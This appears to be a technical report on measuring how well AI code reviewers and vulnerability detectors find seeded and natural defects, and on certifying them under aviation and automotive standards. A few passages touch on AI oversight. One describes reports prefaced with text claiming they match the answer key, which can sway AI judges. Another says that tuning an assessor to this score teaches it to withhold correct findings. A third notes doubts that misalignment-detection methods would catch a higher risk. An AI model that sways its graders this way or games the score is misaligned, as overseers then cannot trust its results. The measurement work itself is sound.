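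*PROBE* tested its judge on 17,177 pairs of reports, of which 67 were true matches. In each of five runs, the judge found 65 or 66 of them and accepted at most one false match. The error rate must be this low because the number of pairs grows quickly. With 60 reports and 40 listed defects, there are 2,400 pairs, and a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of the non-matching pairs would create about 24 false matches.

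In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested three judges on altered copies of an answer key for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). All three accepted all 120 reports that were still essentially correct. GPT-5 accepted 3 of 120 wrong reports, and 4 of 120 when the reports began with text claiming that they matched the key. The other two judges, both newer models, accepted one in each group, apparently because of a flaw in that test case. Real reports are often vaguer than altered copies of the answer, so error rates in practice are probably higher. An assessor writes the text that the judge reads, so testers should check whether confident wording affects the verdict.

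Code review comments are harder to match. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) measured how well automated methods agreed with people, using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. AI judges that checked whether a comment identified a particular defect scored 0.67 to 0.73. Older methods, which count shared words and phrases, scored 0.21 and 0.27.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had judges sort comments into hits on the known defect, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three experts on 72% of 60 comments. Pairs of experts agreed on only 48% to 75%, so the task itself causes much of the disagreement. Most of Claude's errors were hits that it labeled as valid suggestions.

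The choice of judge matters much more for unmatched comments than for matched ones. When three judges scored the same set of comments by GPT-5-mini, the share of known defects found was 21%, 23% and 26%, while the share of useful comments (hits plus valid suggestions) was 75%, 37% and 96%. The 96% came from GPT-5.4, which scored all nine review systems higher than the other judges did, so bias toward a related model does not fully explain the result.

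A judge can also be too lenient when assessing code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that GPT-4 tended to approve faulty programs and its verdicts agreed only weakly with test results (kappa 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python). GPT-4 is an old model, but a judge with the same bias would dismiss correct reports of unlisted defects.

### Bounds on precision

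Suppose an assessor makes 60 reports about a program with 40 listed defects, and 30 of the reports each match a different defect. Its recall on the list is 30/40, or 75%. Its precision depends on the other 30 reports:

Lowest possible precision = 30 / 60 = 50%

Highest possible precision = 60 / 60 = 100%

Published figures often sit at or near one end of this range. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) plants 150 errors in 30 artefacts and counts every other finding as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies an error that was already there. *Beyond Code Reasoning*, by contrast, counts plausible but unconfirmed observations as correct. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) uses the clumsy but accurate term "ground-truth-relative false positives" for unmatched reports and warns that they are not necessarily wrong.

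The tester can narrow the range by checking a random sample. If 9 of 15 unmatched reports turn out to be real, then about 18 of all 30 probably are:

Estimated precision = (30 + 18) / 60 = 80%

The 95% confidence interval for precision is about 70% to 88%. Even without statistics, the check shows that precision is between 65% and 90%, because at least 9 of the unmatched reports are right and at least 6 are wrong.

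Some reports are hard to check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 flags on programs that had passed a hidden set of tests. For two flags, an input extracted from the flag made the program's output differ from the reference solution's. For nine, the outputs matched, and the other nine yielded no valid input. Even a difference does not prove a defect, because the specification may allow both outputs.

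*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives such cases a third verdict, "unverifiable". Suppose that, of the 15 reports in the example, 9 were real, 3 were wrong and 3 were unverifiable. The estimate would then range from 80% to 90%, depending on whether the last three were real. Leaving them out would give about 88% and hide the uncertainty.

False alarms are easier to measure in places that someone has already shown to be safe. *RealVuln* includes 120 pieces of code that look suspicious but are harmless, so reporting the suspected flaw in any of them is a false alarm even if the defect list is incomplete. When a test pairs faulty code with its repaired version, the repaired version serves the same purpose, but only for the defect that was repaired.

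### Pooling reports from several assessors

The tester could add the 18 extra defects to the list, but the assessor's recall would then rise from 75% to 48/58, or 83%, without any change in its reports. A fairer list also includes defects that other assessors found. Pooling builds one as follows:

1. Several assessors examine the same program independently.
2. The tester merges reports that describe the same defect.
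3. Reviewers check each merged report without knowing which assessor made it.
4. The confirmed reports join the list, and the tester scores every assessor against it.

NIST modeled its tool expositions on the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of search-engine evaluations that made pooling a standard way to judge search results.

Merging duplicate findings also takes work. Ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on the 20 projects in *PROBE* produced 27,737 findings, which the researchers merged into 7,472 distinct ones. To identify duplicates, an AI judge compared 180,287 pairs of findings for $1,007. Separately, using AI to check whether findings were real cost $0.86 per finding, so checking all 7,472 would cost about $6,400.

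A pool still lacks the defects that every assessor missed, so recall measured against it is too high. It also puts new assessors at a disadvantage, because defects that only they can find are not in the pool. The tester should check a new assessor's unmatched reports before comparing its score with the others' scores.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two assessors to estimate how many defects both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

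Suppose assessor A finds 40 defects and assessor B finds 30, with 20 in common. B has found half of A's defects. If B also found half of all the defects, its 30 finds imply a total of 60:

Estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Found by at least one = 40 + 30 − 20 = 50

Estimated missed by both = 60 − 50 = 10

Mills's error-seeding formula works the same way, with the planted errors in place of A's finds.

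The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a defect because A found it. In practice, some defects are easy for both to find and others are hard for both. If the program has another 40 defects that neither assessor can detect, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 stay the same, so the estimate is still 60 although the true total is 100.

Wireshark had 75 known bugs, so its results show how large this error can be. The estimates below use the number of bugs each tool found and the overlaps that Delaitre and colleagues published.

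| Pair of tools | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and H | 8 and 12 | 8 | 12 |
| E and H | 12 and 12 | 10 | 14 |
| C and H | 17 and 12 | 8 | 26 |
| B and K | 13 and 8 | 2 | 52 |
| G and K | 8 and 8 | 1 | 64 |

The eight tools that found any bugs form 28 pairs, and every pair gives an estimate below the known total of 75. The median estimate is about 25, a third of that total. The closest estimate, 64, comes from a pair with only one bug in common, and a second shared bug would have halved it to 32.

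AI assessors have the same problem, even when they come from different companies. In *PROBE*, other models had an 87% chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna had found in all nine runs, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna had always missed. Repeating the same model doesn't help much. Two runs of Luna produced about 2,774 findings each, with 57% in common, which gives an estimate of about 4,900 distinct findings in total. Ten runs produced 7,472. Not all of these are real bugs, but an estimate based on two similar runs can still fall far short of what is left to find.

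The estimate is instead too high if the assessors specialize in different defects, because they then have few finds in common. Pairing an AI reviewer with a fuzzer would reduce the shared blind spots, but the tester might not know which error was larger.

Estimates based on the rate of repairs are no more reliable in the long run. *PROBE* fitted three curves to the 18 months of repairs. The curves were fairly similar within that period, but they predicted 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859 eventual repairs of bugs in the original code.

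### AI detectors on whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) compared five specialized AI detectors, two general coding agents and four static analyzers. A later revision added tests with GPT-5.4. The study used 265 known vulnerabilities to measure recall, and also 24 current projects or parts of projects for which nobody had a list of vulnerabilities. The table shows results for three of the assessors, calculated from the published counts.

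| Assessor | Known vulnerabilities found | Precision on the known set, counting unmatched warnings as false | Warnings on current projects | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 165 (62%) | 46% | 44 | 80% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 192 (72%) | 31% | 131 | 21% |
| CodeQL, a static analyzer | 37 (14%) | 3% | 6,874 | about 23% |

The specialized detectors mostly did worse than the general agents. With GPT-5.4, one detector found 2 of the 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and another found none. Many assessors failed to recognize a project's own functions for allocating and freeing memory. When the researchers supplied a list of these functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%.

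On the known set, Li and colleagues counted unmatched warnings in the vulnerable files as false. They acknowledge that some could be real but argue that most are not, because the tools raise so many false alarms. That argument is reasonable for most of the tools but not for Codex, since 35 of its 44 warnings on current projects were judged real. Codex's 46% is therefore better treated as a lower bound.

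Codex also judged the warnings on the current projects, including its own. People checked 621 of its verdicts and found 94% of them accurate. They sampled up to five warnings of each verdict for every tool and project, which should have covered all 44 of Codex's own. But the 94% is an average over all the tools, so it does not show how accurately Codex judged its own warnings.

The sampling also affects CodeQL's result. The researchers checked at most 300 warnings per tool and project, but 6,345 of CodeQL's warnings came from one program, the multimedia tool gpac. Of all the CodeQL warnings they checked, 15% were real. Weighting each project by its total number of warnings raises the estimate to the 23% in the table, because gpac had a higher share of real warnings than most other projects.

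### Real defects outside the list

AI assessors now find many real defects that nobody has listed, as Korda and Evron's system did. In *PROBE*, no configuration exceeded 8.1% precision against the list of bugs that maintainers had fixed. But when a panel of AI judges tried to demonstrate a sample of the findings with working examples, it confirmed 84% of those that matched nothing on the list.

One of the researchers graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that neither considered inconclusive. The other 49 are more than a quarter of the 180, so the 84% precision estimate is less certain than it looks. Even so, the true precision is very unlikely to be close to 8%.

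A suite that counts real but unlisted defects as errors can rank assessors in the wrong order. Suppose two assessors each find 30 of the 40 listed defects. The first reports nothing else, and the second also reports 30 real defects that are not on the list. Both get the same recall, but the first gets 100% precision and the second gets 50%, although the second found twice as many defects. A developer who tuned an assessor to this score would train it to withhold correct reports. As with the mistakes in Juliet's answer list, the problem gets worse as assessors improve.

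If every true report earned full credit, an assessor could get high precision by making many correct but trivial remarks. *PROBE* estimates that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8% of the known defects. Testers should therefore publish recall on the listed defects separately from the number of confirmed new ones, grade the new ones by severity, and state how many reports they could not resolve.

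## Turning a test score into a reliability estimate

A recall of 80% describes one assessor's results on one set of defects. To predict how the assessor will do on other defects, the tester has to treat the known ones as a sample.

### What a perfect score supports

If an assessor's true recall is r and the faults in a test are independent of one another, its chance of finding all n faults is r^n. An assessor with 90% recall would find all 10 faults in a test 35% of the time, so a perfect score on 10 faults is weak evidence that recall is above 90%.

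The usual convention is to rule out any recall that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest recall that remains is the 95% lower bound:

r^n = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

A perfect score on 29 faults supports a recall of at least 90%, one on 59 faults supports at least 95%, and one on 299 supports at least 99%.

Good assessors often fail such a test. An assessor with a true recall of 95% finds all 29 faults only 23% of the time. Using more faults lets the tester allow some misses.

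| Misses allowed | Faults needed to support 90% recall | Faults needed to support 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 |

The tester has to choose a row before the test and count every attempt. An assessor with 90% recall has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-fault test. If its developer tries ten prompts that each give 90% recall, each on 29 new faults, the chance that at least one passes is 38%.

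Most scores include misses that nobody planned for, and an interval is then more useful than a pass mark. NIST publishes recipes for several kinds. The Wilson interval, which gave the range of 67% to 89% for 40 faults out of 50, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n is the number of faults and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the assessor finds 160 of 200 faults, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. Halving its width takes about four times as many faults.

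### Variants and repeated runs

These formulas treat every fault as separate evidence, which is wrong for variants of one mistake, such as Juliet's, because an assessor tends to find or miss them together. Suppose a suite of 300 faults consists of ten variants each of 30 mistakes. A common correction is

Effective number of faults = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per mistake and ρ measures how similar the results are within a group of variants. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the assessor always finds all of a group or none. The table shows what this does to a score of 240 out of 300.

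| Similarity (ρ) | Effective number of faults | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 75–84% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 68–88% |
| 1 | 30 | 63–90% |

The tester can estimate ρ from the results unless the assessor finds everything. In that case, the results contain no information about ρ, and the safe choice is to count each mistake once.

Running the assessor again on the same faults does not enlarge the sample. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on finding flaws in metal parts, explains this with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than the first inspector did. Likewise, ten runs of an AI assessor on 50 faults produce 500 results but sample only 50 faults. The extra runs still help measure how consistent the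 assessor is.

### Base rates

Precision is usually lower in ordinary work than on paired material, because faulty items are rarer. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share b of faulty items,

Precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to an assessor with 80% recall that flags 5% of sound items.

| Share of items that are faulty | Reports that are right | Cleared items that are faulty |
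|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The last column can make a useless assessor look good. Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* gives an example with 30 defective items among 10,000 and a test that is no better than a coin toss. 99.7% of the items it clears are sound, but only because 99.7% of all the items are sound.

For half of this assessor's reports to be right when 1% of items are faulty, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. Showing that the rate is this low takes many clean items. The Department of Defense advises at least 100 opportunities for a false alarm when the rate must be below 1%. That is a bare minimum, since an inspector with no false alarms in 100 opportunities could still have a true rate of up to 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean items without a false alarm, by the same calculation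 as for recall.

### Estimating how many defects are left

Harlan Mills's error-seeding formula uses the score to estimate the number of natural defects still in a program. Suppose a tester seeds 50 faults, and the assessor finds 40 of them and also 24 natural defects. If it finds both kinds at the same rate,

natural defects found / all natural defects = seeded faults found / all seeded faults

All natural defects = 24 × 50 / 40 = 30

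So 6 natural defects should be left. The tester has to confirm the 24 first, because false reports would raise the estimate.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, treats the search for errors as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Its example shows how unstable the estimate is when the numbers are small. A program has 100 errors, 20 of them marked, and a programmer finds 25. If 5 of the 25 are marked, the estimate of the total is 100, which is correct. If 4 are marked, the estimate is 125, and if 6 are marked, it is 83.

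In the example with 50 seeded faults, the interval for recall implies a total of 27 to 36 natural defects, of which 3 to 12 have not been found. The range would be somewhat wider if it also accounted for chance in how many natural defects were found.

A difference between seeded and natural defects matters much more. If the assessor finds natural defects at 9/29 of the rate for seeded ones, as the average tool did in Wireshark, its recall on natural defects is about 25%. The 24 it found then imply a total of about 97, so about 73 remain unfound rather than 6. Seeding 5,000 faults would make the estimate of 6 more precise without correcting it.

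The formula assumes that natural and seeded defects are equally easy to find, and that assumption failed. The Polytechnic report recognized that the formula, like capture-recapture, may in effect count only the easier bugs. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports roughly this result in practice. People tend to seed simple faults, and the method has worked for errors that are easy to find but not for difficult ones.

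An early paper, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, was more favorable to the assumption that seeded and natural errors are about equally hard to find. The researchers seeded errors into 17 Pascal programs that did the same job, making 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed. Both kinds of error could be arbitrarily hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption.

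That conclusion is too favorable, because the formula works only if the two groups' averages match, and groups that cover the same range can have very different averages. A stranger problem in the experiment was that a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one.

### Notches and cracks

Engineers who inspect metal parts have the same problem with artificial flaws, and they have worked out formal rules for it. Their measure is the probability of detection (POD), which is recall for cracks of a given size. Large cracks are easier to find, so the engineers estimate a curve instead of a single number. The Department of Defense describes the aim as determining the largest crack that an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. When inspectors give only yes-or-no answers, the procedure is as follows:

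1. Prepare at least 60 places with cracks of various known sizes, and at least three times as many without.
2. Have ordinary inspectors, not just the best one, examine them under normal working conditions without knowing where the cracks are.
3. Fit a curve to the results, such as ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = c + d × size, where c and d are constants.
4. Find the size at which POD reaches 90%, and take the upper 95% confidence limit for that size.

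The result, called a90/95, is the usual measure of an inspection's capability. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) calls this 90/95 target best practice but cites an earlier account that describes the target's basis as arbitrary.

NASA also accepts a simpler test, in which an inspector examines 29 specimens with flaws of one target size. Finding all 29 supports a POD of 90%, by the calculation at the start of this section. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs as few as 10 specimens because it uses the strength of the instrument's signal. The method assumes that the signals follow a normal curve, which is hard to check with 10 specimens.

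An AI assessor's confidence scores might allow a similar saving, but they could differ from its decisions about what to report. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) uses yes-or-no results because of a comparable problem with signal strength, which alone leaves out the inspector's judgment.

Software defects have no obvious equivalent of crack length. A tester could plot recall against the number of functions that a defect involves, but two defects that involve the same number could still differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Even a good curve is not enough to estimate what remains after an inspection, because that also depends on how common cracks of each size are, according to the aircraft engineering handbook on the AFGROW website.

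Specimens with real cracks are expensive, so engineers often cut notches with electric sparks instead. *Discussion of Open Issues on Cracks Versus Notches* (Thompson, Forsyth and Lindgren, 2007) explains why the two give different signals. A notch is an open slot, while a crack may follow the grain of the metal, contain oxides and have faces that touch. Eddy-current inspection detects how a flaw disturbs electric currents in the metal, and current can pass through a crack where its faces touch.

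Piotrowski and Bode (2006), in *NDT Comparison of In-service Cracks, Manufactured Cracks and EDM Notches*, measured the difference in signal between natural cracks and notches, mostly using cracks from a retired Boeing 727. The table shows how long a natural crack had to be to give the same average signal as a 0.1-inch notch.

| Eddy-current method | Equivalent natural crack |
|---|---|
| Medium frequency, pencil probe | 0.110 inch |
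| Low frequency, sliding probe | 0.225 inch |
| Low frequency, rotating probe | 0.240 inch |
| Remote field (cracked metal reassembled with new parts) | 0.080 inch |

A notch is thus a good substitute for a crack with one method but a poor one with another. An engineer who tested the rotating probe on notches would greatly overestimate its ability to find cracks. The signals from natural cracks also varied much more than those from notches, so a single correction factor can match their average but not their spread.

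The U.S. Air Force's *Revised Initial Flaw Size Assumptions for Slow Crack Growth (SCG) Metallic Structures* (2013) turns this into a rule for pins and fasteners. Engineers may use notches only when testing eddy-current inspections. They must either measure the ratio of notch signals to crack signals, or assume that a notch gives twice the signal of a crack and correct for it. Testers of AI assessors could adopt the same rule, but they have no physical theory for choosing a safe ratio.

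### When a score calibrates an AI assessor

A known-defect score calibrates an assessor if it predicts, within a stated margin, the share of natural defects that the assessor will find in ordinary work. Five conditions have to hold:

1. **Equal difficulty.** Within each class of defect, the assessor finds natural and seeded defects equally often, or the tester has measured the ratio.
2. **The right mix.** The classes have the same proportions as in the target code, or the tester reweights the score.
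3. **Enough distinct faults.** The interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand, after allowing for variants.
4. **No special knowledge.** The assessor has not seen the answers and behaves as it does in ordinary work. The Department of Defense has a similar rule that specimens must not become familiar to the inspectors.
5. **The same setup.** The model, prompt, tools, file access and spending limit are the ones in everyday use.

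The last condition means that a score expires. The Department of Defense calls for a new demonstration after any change to the inspection process, and the Air Force requires inspectors to requalify at least every three years. An AI assessor may change several times a year, and its developer may not announce every change.

If the tester only needs a minimum for recall, the first condition can be weaker. Koshti and colleagues accept artificial flaws whose signals are the same as those of natural flaws or smaller, because any error then makes the estimate of detection too low rather than too high. Seeded faults that are harder to find than natural defects would likewise give a minimum for recall. But the tester has to confirm that they are harder for the particular assessor being tested, since a language model can easily find some faults that a static analyzer misses.

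Meeting the conditions at the time of the test does not guarantee the same performance afterwards. Koshti and colleagues report that inspectors do not always perform as well in practice as they did when tested, and recommend monitoring the signals from parts assumed to be sound. A company could similarly track how many problems its AI assessor reports per 1,000 lines of code. A sudden change would be a reason to repeat the test, though a steady number would not prove that recall had stayed the same.

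### Checking with a small sample of natural defects

Equal difficulty is the condition most likely to fail, and only natural defects can test it.

1. Collect natural defects from the same kind of code. They should come from independent tests or failures in use, and not from the assessor's own reports.
2. Decide how large a gap between natural and seeded recall would be acceptable.
3. Mix the natural defects with seeded faults and clean code, and run the assessor with its everyday settings.
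4. Have someone score the reports without knowing which defects are natural.
5. Calculate an interval for the gap, not just a significance test.

Suppose the assessor finds 40 of 50 seeded faults and 18 of 30 natural defects. The detection rates differ by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 40. These results are as compatible with a gap of 40 points as with no gap, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the two kinds of defect are equally hard to find.

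A sample of 30 is enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Wireshark. With a gap that large, the assessor would find only 7 or 8 of the natural defects, and the interval would exclude any gap below about 30 points. Ruling out a moderate gap takes a much larger sample. If true recall is 80% for both seeded faults and natural defects, the tester needs about 200 of each for an 80% chance of showing that natural recall is no more than 10 points lower. Even with unlimited seeded faults, the tester needs about 100 natural defects.

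The small sample is still useful because it measures natural recall directly. The assessor found 18 of its 30 defects, a recall of 60%, with an interval from 42% to 75%. In the program where the assessor found 24 natural defects, 60% recall implies a total of 40, with 16 still undetected. The recall interval puts the number undetected between 8 and 33, a wide range but more trustworthy than the original estimate of 6.

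If the same assessor reviews another program of the same kind, the tester can reasonably multiply later seeded scores by 60/80, or 0.75, instead of collecting more natural defects. Reusing this ratio for a new model is risky, just as a correction for one eddy-current probe does not suit another. In Wireshark, the ratio of existing-bug recall to injected-bug recall ranged from 0 to almost 0.9 across the eight tools, so the tester should measure it again whenever the model changes.

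## What a certifier can conclude from a known-defect test

A certifier, such as an aviation authority, must decide how far a manufacturer may rely on an assessor to argue that its product is safe. The safety standards for aircraft and cars already have rules for this, written for conventional tools. How much evidence they require depends mainly on what would happen if the tool made a mistake and whether a later check would catch it.

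### Aircraft software and DO-330

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, divides software into levels based on the effects a failure could have, such as catastrophic effects at level A and minor ones at level D. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts following both standards as one way to comply with its rules, as stated in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

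If a tool replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the manufacturer has to qualify the tool, which means testing and documenting it to a set level. The table shows the levels given in LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, a toolmaker's guide. TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
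| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify cutting other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the one check that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An assessor that only reports defects belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on what the manufacturer claims. An analyzer that checks code against a coding standard belongs in the last row, but it moves up a row if the manufacturer also cites a clean result as a reason to do less testing.

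*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains what evidence each level requires. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do, tests that it does so in its working environment, and checks whether any of its known problems matter. The tool's developer need not supply anything. TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool and verification that the tool matches it. A language model's behavior comes from training, so it is hard to see how anyone could write such a description for one. TQL-5 is therefore the more realistic level for an AI assessor.

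Users of a tool can include a known-defect test in their own testing. For example, a manufacturer that needs an analyzer to report every uninitialized variable can run it on programs with and without that defect. An AI assessor will probably never meet a requirement to report every instance of a defect, so the requirement would have to state a rate, such as reporting 90% of missing range checks. It is an open question whether an authority would accept such a requirement.

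DO-178C relies on successive checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Before an authority lets a manufacturer drop a human review, it needs to know how many of the faults the assessor misses would be caught by the reviewers. Suppose the assessor finds 90 of 100 seeded faults and the reviewers find 80. If the reviewers find 8 of the 10 that the assessor missed, dropping the review raises the number of undetected faults from 2 to 10. If they find none of the 10, the number stays at 10. The assessor's recall is 90% in both cases, so the authority also needs the reviewers' results on the same faults.

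Pothon describes another approach, based on a tool's service history. If a later check has never found an error in code that the tool passed, the manufacturer may propose dropping the check. But those projects may have had no errors left to find, and the next project may have some. Running the later check on seeded faults that the tool missed would show whether the check is still useful.

### Cars and ISO 26262

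ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a similar process. The manufacturer first records the tool's version, settings, purpose and computing environment, as Bagnara explains in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*. It then makes two ratings, defined in Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*:

- **Tool impact** is TI1 if a tool error could not lead to a safety violation, and TI2 otherwise. Failing to detect an error counts, as Siemens points out in its guidance for chip designers, so an assessor that anyone relies on is normally TI2.
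- **Tool error detection** is TD1 if the manufacturer has high confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, a tool rated TI1 or TD1 needs no qualification. For other tools, the standard lists four kinds of evidence: successful past use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation tests, and development under a safety standard. It recommends the last two over the others for the most safety-critical functions.

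A known-defect test can serve as a validation test and support the rating for error detection. Suppose an assessor misses 20 seeded faults and the manufacturer's later tests catch 19 of them. The later tests' recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 99%. The standard attaches no percentages to "high" and "medium", so the certifier has to decide whether this result justifies "high" confidence.

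### AI tools under these rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have not settled how to treat AI assessors. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They exclude AI verification tools without independent human checks, according to a summary on a drone website, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) is more flexible about AI tools in general. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk, though the paper gives no method for doing so.

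Engineers raised the same problem in June 2026 at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a slide deck from the workshop, questions whether anyone can qualify a tool with probabilistic results, and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives. It concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Known-defect tests are meant to produce such estimates, so they could at least partly answer the second question.

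The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. ELISA's slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), mention the draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools and give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI.

Until then, how much work an assessor saves depends largely on what counts as human verification. A person who reads an assessor's reports can tell whether they are right, but not what defects the assessor missed. FAS's *FTP 1055*, an informational paper from a forum of aviation software specialists, waives qualification for a checking tool only if the independent verification also confirms the activity that the tool replaces. For an assessor, that means searching the code again, which would cancel most of the saving.

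### Fictitious threats in airport screening

Airports have long used seeded tests during live screening. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, a screener who does not respond in time sees a message that they missed a projected image. Other messages confirm a correct detection or indicate that an alarm did not match any projected image.

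Without these images, an airport would have almost no record of how well its screeners detect threats, because real threats are so rare. The records can also reveal problems that a short examination would miss. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, cites a study of projection data in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. A certifier could likewise use seeded faults to see whether an AI assessor's recall drops late in a long review.

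Judging one screener is harder. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining results over time to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of images that represents the prohibited items. They also advise allowing for each item's difficulty, its viewing angle, the objects overlapping it and the complexity of the bag. Otherwise a screener who got easy images would look better than an equally good colleague.

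The method has other weaknesses that would also affect tests of AI assessors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial. A screener might therefore notice the insertion instead of the threat. When a screener raises an alarm on a bag with no projected image, the alarm may be false or the bag may contain a real threat, so somebody still has to check the bag.

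Projection also changes the detection rate it measures, because people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and the inserted images make threats more common. The measured rate therefore applies only while the airport keeps inserting images. If an AI assessor keeps memory between reviews, regular seeding could change its behavior too.

### Steps for the certifier

1. **Fix the claim first.** Before the test, record the assessor's exact setup, the defect types and the pass mark.
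2. **Give the suite to an outside custodian.** The assessor's developer and the manufacturer both benefit from a pass, so neither should write the faults or hold the answers. The UK has a comparable arrangement for cabin baggage, where an outside company creates and manages the threat images, as described in QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The custodian should also log who has seen each fault, because a fault that reaches the developer may end up in training data.
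3. **Seed some faults into ordinary work.** The custodian submits them, and one person at the manufacturer who takes no part in the reviews holds the list and can block the release.
4. **Include clean items** to measure false alarms.
5. **Give the same faults to the later checks.** This shows which of the assessor's misses they would catch.
6. **Repeat the test after every update.**

The last step, repeating checks after the tool changes, will probably cost the most. DO-330 calls for an analysis of which checks to repeat. The developer of a conventional analyzer can often show that an update affects only certain functions. Retraining a language model can affect any of its behavior, so a certifier can't safely carry over any earlier result.

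Overall recall can also stay the same while recall on one type of fault falls. Suppose a suite of 100 faults includes 20 missing authorization checks. The old version of the assessor misses 10 faults, 2 of them in authorization. The new version also misses 10, but all of them are in authorization. Overall recall is still 90%, while recall on authorization faults has fallen from 90% to 50%.

Supporting a claim of 95% recall with one miss allowed takes 93 faults, so certifying five defect types separately takes 465. If the assessor is updated four times a year and each update is tested on new faults, the custodian needs 1,860 faults a year. Certifying one version and having the manufacturer keep using it would take fewer faults, but the developer must agree to keep that version available and unchanged.

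### Claims the score supports

A pass can support a statement such as "This version of the assessor, with the recorded settings, finds at least 90% of missing authorization checks of the kinds in the suite, in Java services like those tested, with 95% confidence." The statement covers only seeded faults unless the test also included a sample of natural defects.

The score cannot support the claim that a program has no missing authorization checks, because that also depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose programs of this kind have an average of λ such defects, scattered at random, and the assessor finds each with probability r. Then

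Chance that none remain after the review = e^(−λ(1 − r))

If an assessor has 95% recall and developers repair everything it finds, the chance that no defects remain is 95% when the expected number of defects at the start (λ) is 1, 61% when λ is 10, and under 1% when λ is 100. To claim that a type of defect is absent, a manufacturer needs a proof, or a sound analyzer of the kind that NIST checks with its Ockham criteria.

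A clean report is weak evidence if the assessor might have missed a problem. In October 2026, the evaluator METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

### When AI also writes and scores the test

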